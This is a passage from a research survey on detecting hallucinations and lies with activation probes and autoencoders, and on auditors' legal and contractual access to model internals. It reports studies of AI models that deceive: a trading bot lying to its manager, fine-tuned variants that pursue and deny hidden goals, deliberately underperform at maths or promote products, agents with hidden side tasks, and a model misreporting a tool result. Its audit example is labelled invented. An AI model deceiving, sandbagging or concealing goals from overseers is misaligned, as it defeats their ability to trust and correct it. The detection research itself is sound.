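| Detector | Long answers, Llama 8B | Long answers, Llama 70B | Trivia, Llama 8B | Trivia, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.902 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
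| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.983 |

This helps explain why Roy and colleagues found that output confidence outperformed probes. They used short trivia questions, and entropy beat the linear probe on such questions for the 8B model here too. In long answers, the next token can be uncertain merely because there are many good ways to continue the sentence, so uncertainty is a poorer guide to whether the answer is true.

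The LoRA version for the 70B model found 72% of the invented entities in long answers, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In an answer with 10 invented entities and 40 real ones, it would flag about 7 of the invented and 4 of the real. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. When they used the probe to stop the model and make it answer "I don't know", errors fell meaningfully, but the model also lost about half of its correct answers. The probes can also miss false relationships between real entities, such as a real author paired with someone else's book.

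Attaching the LoRA changes the target model's computation, but a training penalty kept the effect on the model's output very small. With the penalty, the AUROC for the 8B model was 0.89.

Probes trained on one model also detected fabrications in other models' answers, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the model they were trained on. A probe on Llama can't read Mistral's internal states, so it must be responding to how well Mistral's text fits the information Llama has learned, or to wording that is common in fabrications. An investigator can therefore use an open model to check a transcript when the target model's activations are unavailable, but a high score isn't evidence that the target internally represented its answer as false.

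### From errors to lies

A web search can show that a citation doesn't exist, but not whether the model knew that. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues addressed this problem in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), which several later studies build on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how they trained their probe. The researchers write a true statement, such as a fact about the blue whale, into the transcript as the model's response. In one copy the system prompt tells the model to be honest, and in the other it tells the model to be dishonest. They train a linear probe to predict from the response's activations which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe's input ends before the statement turns out true or false.

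The words of the response are the same in both copies, so the probe can't rely on them. It could still learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest rather than a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore tested it in scenarios where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the AUROCs on held-out strategic deception were between 0.96 and 0.999.

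The same paper explains why a probe trained only on honest answers would be hard to interpret. If the model is always supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is also the one the task requires, so the probe could learn either. When a yes/no task later requires a lie, the two answers are opposites. A probe that has learned the required answer might then have an AUROC of 0.9 for that answer and therefore 0.1 for the truth. An investigator who saw only the 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the model was hiding what it knew.

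Probes often score high when they are tested on the same kind of deception they were trained on. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 0.999, which was 0.442 above a classifier that used only word counts, so word counts alone don't explain the probe's score. But models may not encode deception in a single direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode it, depending on the model.

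Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to cover more kinds of deception with more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false, and trained probes of several sizes. The largest is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They tested the probes on agents that had a hidden task besides the user's. After each action, software inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the probe compared the activations for the answers "No" and "Yes". On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions.

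The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because activations can carry information from the agents' system prompts, which the language models didn't see. The researchers had instructed the agents to carry out the hidden tasks. But detecting that instruction wouldn't have been enough, because the harmless early steps of the same runs counted as negatives.

### A mistake, a role or a lie

To measure how often a deception probe is wrong, a researcher needs answers that are known to be lies and answers that are known not to be. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't have enough of them. They are interested in strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false answer can have at least four other explanations:

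- The model may be mistaken.
- It may have a conditioned response. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- It may be playing a role. Given a prompt about guarding a secret facility, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own posture and expression like a novelist. Asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
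- The prompt may have changed what it believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept to this even under questioning, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity. The prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot, and nobody can tell from the transcript whether the model is deceiving a manager or writing a story about a bot that deceives one.

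With animals, researchers can separate reflex from strategy by varying what the audience believes. A dog that whines to go out and then just plays may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that suggests a habit. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models, but Smith and colleagues point out that the results are harder to interpret. We can usually guess what an animal wants and then infer its beliefs from its actions. We may not know what a language model wants or believes, and any change to the prompt can change its beliefs or start a new role. Similarly, Denamganaï points out that anyone who labels a description of an activation as true has either worked out what the model knows or assumed it.

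A probe trained on simple lies might work perfectly on strategic ones, so the argument doesn't imply that deception probes fail. But nobody could demonstrate that such a probe works on strategic lies, and an operator would need that demonstration before stopping a deployment because of its score.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving intent out. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain the truth, for example in a tool's output. The model may give the true answer reliably once the researchers remove the pressure on it. Or its training may have required it to learn the truth. Smith and colleagues had found this target promising, but warned that role-play and changed beliefs cause problems here too.

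*Rift* (2026) tries to distinguish lies from ignorance by comparing the activations that produce identical wrong answers. In two small GPT-2 models, a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy was more than twice as high when the answer conflicted with what the model had learned. According to the paper, the measure does not always distinguish deception from uncertainty.

### Models trained to deny a hidden goal

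The main way to address the labelling problem is to train a model to lie. Researchers who have trained a goal into a model organism know that its denial of that goal is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight variants of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared each variant's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

They also tried two alternatives to the probe. The first asked an activation oracle "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" and made it choose between A for yes and B for no. Its score is the share of probability on "no". The second asked the variant itself whether it had responded truthfully and measured the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The last three columns show how many lies each method caught with false alarms limited to 2%.

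| Hidden goal or knowledge | Probe, AUROC | Probe | Oracle | Own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.935 | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.913 | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.913 | 37% | 31% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.904 | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Underperforming in maths | 0.626 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| User is female | 0.806 | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| User is male | 0.830 | 25% | 88% | 61% |
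| Promoting a cloud provider | 0.997 | 94% | 99% | 89% |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of the lies about self-promotion. The models' own reports did about as well as the probe overall, so an investigator who can see token probabilities should check those reports first. The oracle's raw scores were more useful than its answers would have been. For five of the eight variants, its scores for lies were mostly below 0.5, so it would have classified most of the lies as truthful, but those scores were still higher than its scores for honest denials.

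In another test, two variants gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This control, with matching text and different states, rules out text inversion as the explanation. Cooney, Africa and Irving, who built seven of the eight variants, had found a much lower median AUROC of 0.75 with their own probe. In a similar comparison, the largest probe in *Telling FIBS* reached 0.94.

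However, lying that researchers train into a model may differ from lying that arises on its own. Fine-tuning shapes what a model writes, so it may teach the model to deny certain things without holding any belief about them. Smith and colleagues add that the better a model conceals a belief, the harder it is to confirm that the model has one. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore kept only lies where the variant's written reasoning revealed the goal. They hid that reasoning from the probe, but the test still excludes lies that a model never reasons about in writing, and investigators most need a probe for those.

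The probe missed nearly all of the maths variant's lies, and so did the oracle. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the variant may not have believed it had the goal, in which case the probe was right. When they added an example of the variant underperforming to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as support for their explanation, but the added example also made the variant's denial contradict the transcript, and the probe had been trained on falsehoods of that kind. If a missed lie can always be reclassified as a sincere answer, the test can't show that the probe failed.

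The variant that promotes a cloud provider does so only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the variant's denials. Those denials may be sincere, since the variant behaves normally with free users. An investigator who tested it only as a free user would miss the promotion.

Falsehoods that researchers did not train into a model would be better evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But they used only answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of the answers. The judge also assessed whether the answers were true, not whether the models believed them, and a model may have come to believe the official position.

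### What a high score says about one failed answer

Suppose a deployed model gives a customer a false answer, and a deception probe scores it above a threshold that only 2% of honest answers exceed. An investigator can report that the model's activations for this answer were more like the probe's labelled examples of lying than its activations for 98% of honest answers were. This doesn't mean the answer is 98% likely to be a lie, partly because lies may be rare.

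The 2% also doesn't measure how often a probe flags honest mistakes, because the honest answers in most of these tests were true. An investigator who already knows that an answer was false needs that rate to distinguish a lie from a mistake. If a probe flags 50% of lies and 2% of true answers, it is 25 times as likely to flag a lie as a true answer. But if it also flags 25% of honest mistakes, which often come with uncertainty, a flag only doubles the odds that a false answer was a lie. The investigator can measure this rate for the target model by running the probe on questions that the model gets wrong when it has nothing to gain from lying.

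To claim that the model knew the answer was false, the investigator needs evidence from outside the probe. One test is to ask the same question repeatedly without the suspected pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions and kept only those that the model answered the same way all ten times. To claim that the model meant to mislead the customer, the investigator needs further evidence, such as that its answer changes with what the customer already knows. Deception features were active when Opus 4.6 misreported its tool's result, even though it apparently had not planned to mislead anyone. To claim that the detected state caused the answer, the investigator needs to intervene on that state. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it do not always go together.

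## Access to a deployed model's activations, and keeping the reader matched to its version

All the readers described so far take activations as input, but the public interface to a commercial model returns only text and at most some token probabilities. Unless the weights are public, an outside auditor has to get the activations from the developer.

An experiment in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a rough idea of how much this access helps. A language-model agent had to work out what three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to do: give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice and encourage people to take part in extreme sports. When the agent could only exchange text with the original and fine-tuned models, its reports averaged 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it got readings of the models' activations without prompting the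 models, its reports averaged between 2.67 and 3.55, depending on the method. The text-only agent was limited to five prompts, and more prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Who runs the reader

Anthropic ran its own reader before it released Opus 4.6. When a developer does this, outsiders see only the descriptions it publishes. They can test the behaviour a description is meant to explain, for instance by sending the released model English messages and seeing whether it replies in Russian, but they can't check how many descriptions the developer discarded or whether the readings came from the version now deployed.

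Outsiders could verify more without handling the activations. Suppose an auditor sends the developer 400 transcripts, a mix of suspicious and ordinary ones, without saying which are which, and the developer returns the reader's description of each. The auditor can then calculate how often the descriptions of ordinary transcripts raise the same suspicion. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to use the right model.

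An auditor who works inside the developer's systems can choose which tokens to read and can run the controls for text inversion. If the terms allow it, the auditor can also change activations and search the training data, which is how Anthropic's investigators confirmed their explanation of the Russian replies. Everyone else must rely on the auditor's report, so the auditor's right to publish matters nearly as much as access.

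The auditor also needs to confirm that the model on the test machine is the one that users get. Comparing checksums of the two weight files would show whether the files differ, but not whether the operator attaches a LoRA when loading the model. The auditor therefore also has to see how the operator has configured the live service.

If the weights are public, anyone can repeat a reading, try a different reader or intervene on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released both their training code and a set of trained autoencoders for several open models, so a sceptic doesn't have to train one. But many developers publish weights without the training data, which rules out some ways of confirming a reading. A company that offers an open model as a service may also run a modified or compressed copy, so readings from the public weights may not apply to the model its customers use.

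### The European Commission's powers

The strongest legal right to look inside a model belongs to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documents obtained from the provider aren't enough. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a provider that refuses can face a fine. This wording implies access to a model's internals but doesn't mention it explicitly.

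Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't use the word "activations", but they are the most obvious part of that state. Permission to modify them would also cover the interventions an auditor needs in order to claim that a representation caused an answer.

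The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for the provider to prepare its model for the same tests next time.

These powers do not guarantee access to activations. Each decision specifies the access for one evaluation, which must suit that evaluation's objectives, and the Commission may ask only for an API. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use the powers, so a hospital that suspects a fault in a chatbot gets no right to its activations. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible but may shrink the pool considerably, since many of the people who know how to train these readers work for or with developers.

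### Annual audits in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315), which requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

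The audit covers the developer's compliance, not the model itself. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the auditor reports on whether it has. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this task, but the act doesn't mention activations, and it refers to model weights only as something to protect from theft or tampering.

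The act therefore does not mention access to internals, though a developer's own commitments could introduce it. If a developer's framework commits it to screening all traffic with probes, an auditor could reasonably ask for the probes' thresholds and error rates. It is unclear whether "reasonably necessary" also covers the activations needed to recalculate those rates. The developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to review material on the developer's premises. The auditor could still run a reader there, but others would find it difficult to repeat the work.

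The developer has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor examined any internals.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

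Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have lower tiers of access, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

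These terms imply access to internals, because Anthropic's own audits rely on natural language autoencoders and SAEs, and evaluators with equivalent access should be able to use the same tools. However, the terms exclude the model's architecture, which could hinder this work, because anyone who records activations needs to know at least how many layers the model has and which one a recording came from.

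OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Access to internals is explicit in Goodfire's case, since the interpretability company will "analyze model internals".

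Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is closer to a developer running its own reader than to an outside audit, even though the people running the reader come from another company.

The other three evaluators' tasks don't obviously require activations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

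Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Activations could help with both questions. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI could plausibly refuse a request for an unreleased model's activations on any of these grounds.

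Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because none of the four evaluators has an employee's access. He seems right, judging by the published terms. The companies also made these commitments voluntarily, so an evaluator who doesn't get the promised access can do little beyond saying so in public.

### A reader trained on one version of the model

Even an auditor with full access can end up with a reader that doesn't match the deployed model. Researchers train a natural language autoencoder on activations from one layer of one checkpoint, but the operator may be serving a version that has since been fine-tuned, updated or compressed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangerous behaviour that arises earlier in development. Embedded evaluators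 will face this problem constantly, because each additional checkpoint they test may not match the reader. An operator can refit a probe with a few labelled examples, but training a new autoencoder can take hundreds of GPU-hours.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences* tested whether the old autoencoder can simply be reused. The researchers took the four that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models and applied them to fine-tuned versions of those models. For each one they used 20 versions trained to hide a secret word in the game Taboo. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations with what they call the activation shift:

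$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{ft}}, h_{\text{orig}})}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $h_{\text{ft}}$ and $h_{\text{orig}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the same token of the same prompt, and MSE is the average squared difference between their entries after scaling both vectors to a standard length. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. With this scaling, the MSE equals $2(1 - \cos)$, where cos is the vectors' cosine similarity. If the cosine is 0.9 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, the shift is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as a typical neutral prompt's activation lies from the average.

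The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE (the share of variance the autoencoder's reconstruction explains) for prompts about the Taboo game and for neutral prompts.

| Model | Shift, Taboo prompts | FVE change, Taboo prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | FVE change, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
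| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

The autoencoders for the three smaller models worked about as well on the fine-tuned versions as on the originals, and sometimes better. The one for Llama got much worse on Taboo prompts, partly because fine-tuning had moved Llama's activations further and partly because the autoencoder lost more accuracy for the same amount of movement. Its FVE had started higher, though, and even after the drop it was comparable to that of the Qwen autoencoder on the original Qwen.

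The amount of fine-tuning also matters. The Qwen autoencoder showed no significant change on a version trained briefly to sound more human, or on the three versions that give harmful advice. But on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, it failed so badly that the researchers consider it unusable. An auditor can therefore probably keep the old reader after a light fine-tune but not after a major retraining, though nobody has shown how much further training makes a new reader necessary.

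A stable FVE doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder captures what fine-tuning changed. An autoencoder that missed the change entirely would describe each activation as if it came from the original model. If its usual errors were unrelated to the change, its FVE would fall by roughly the size of the shift. For Llama on Taboo prompts, the expected drop would be about 0.72. The actual drop was 0.31, so the autoencoder evidently captured a good part of the change. On neutral prompts, the expected drop is only 0.09 to 0.18, and in three of the four models something else raised FVE by a comparable amount, which could hide such a failure. An auditor who tests the reader only on ordinary conversations could easily conclude that it still works even though it misses what fine-tuning added.

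### Reading the difference between two versions

An auditor who has both versions can test for this directly by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and having the verbalizer describe the result. The verbalizer was never trained on such vectors, so the researchers first checked whether it could handle arithmetic on activations, using word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words' own tokens, the descriptions named the expected answer (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

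For most of the Taboo models, the description of the difference named the secret word, even though the neutral prompts never mentioned it. This worked best at tokens that come before the user's message, such as those of the system prompt and the markers around it. The activations there don't depend on what the user writes and contain no user data, so a developer unwilling to share weights might agree to release a few of these vectors from each version. But for a given model and token, the descriptions usually named the word either nearly every time or almost never, so an auditor would need to try several positions.

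The method did less well on the three versions that give harmful advice. Its average grade was 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, which combines older techniques. The autoencoder's descriptions typically opened with a remark about genre, such as calling the text a blog-style article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent mistook these repeated remarks for the main finding. The Activation Difference Lens also has no trained reader that could be out of date, which is another reason to try it first on a recently updated model.

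Training the autoencoder on activation differences helped much more for Qwen than for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers used six Taboo models and a set of word analogies, and gave the verbalizer a bonus for naming the right word. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the secret word of seven new Taboo models rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen autoencoder also mentioned hints and secrecy less often after training, so training a reader to find one kind of secret may make it worse at describing other things.

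Running a model at lower numerical precision changes its activations even without fine-tuning. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that probes on prompts tolerate this change, but a verbalizer might be more sensitive because it writes a long description from a single vector. An auditor can measure the change by applying the shift formula to the lower-precision and full-precision versions of the same model. If the shift is far below the 0.09 to 0.18 that light fine-tuning caused on neutral prompts, precision is probably a minor concern.

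### What an audit record should contain

Suppose a hospital runs a fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B as a chat assistant, and the assistant has told some patients dose limits meant for clinicians. The hospital has the weights and gives an auditor full access. The auditor's record might look like this (all the results are invented).

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checksum of the weight file; no LoRA attached; 8-bit weights; full system prompt; dates in service |
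| Layer and tokens | Layer 41, last 20 tokens of the user's message, chosen before reading any descriptions |
| Reader | Released autoencoder for the original Gemma-3-27B, trained on that model's activations; four descriptions per token |
| Match to this version | Shift of 0.12 on ordinary conversations and 0.35 on dosage questions; FVE down by 0.03 on both |
| Finding | Descriptions call the user a clinician in 18 of 40 conversations with dangerous advice |
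| False-alarm rate | The same in 6 of 300 dosage conversations with safe advice (2%) |
| Controls | From the text alone, a similar model infers a clinician in 3 of the 40; with activations from the original Gemma, the descriptions do so in 2 |
| Independent confirmation | Fine-tuning data includes clinicians' questions with the job titles removed; after adding "I am a patient" to the 40 messages, 36 answers are safe |
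| Not done or not allowed | No intervention on activations |

The finding means little without the entry below it, which gives the rate in safe conversations. A description calling the user a clinician appeared in 18 of the 40 dangerous conversations (45%) and 6 of the 300 safe ones (2%), so it was 22.5 times as common in the dangerous ones. The 95% interval for the 2% runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and at the upper end the ratio falls to about 10, which is still strong evidence. The comparison is fair only if the auditor reads the same number of tokens in both groups.

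The controls make it unlikely that the reader guessed from the messages or mentions clinicians by habit. The auditor can also point to a cause in the training data without relying on the reader. The record supports the claim that the model tended to treat these patients as clinicians. It doesn't prove that this representation produced the dangerous answers, because nobody intervened on the activations, and it leaves 22 of the 40 conversations unexplained.

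The auditor should keep the activations as well as the descriptions, so that someone else can try a different reader on them later. The 6,800 activations from the hospital's model for these 340 conversations take up about 73 megabytes at two bytes per number. The activations need the same protection as the patients' messages, because a trained inverter can reconstruct much of a text from its activations.

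The last entry matters most when the auditor worked under restrictions. Apollo Research considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If a developer refused to let an auditor intervene, or showed it only selected layers, the auditor would need the same right to fill in that entry honestly.
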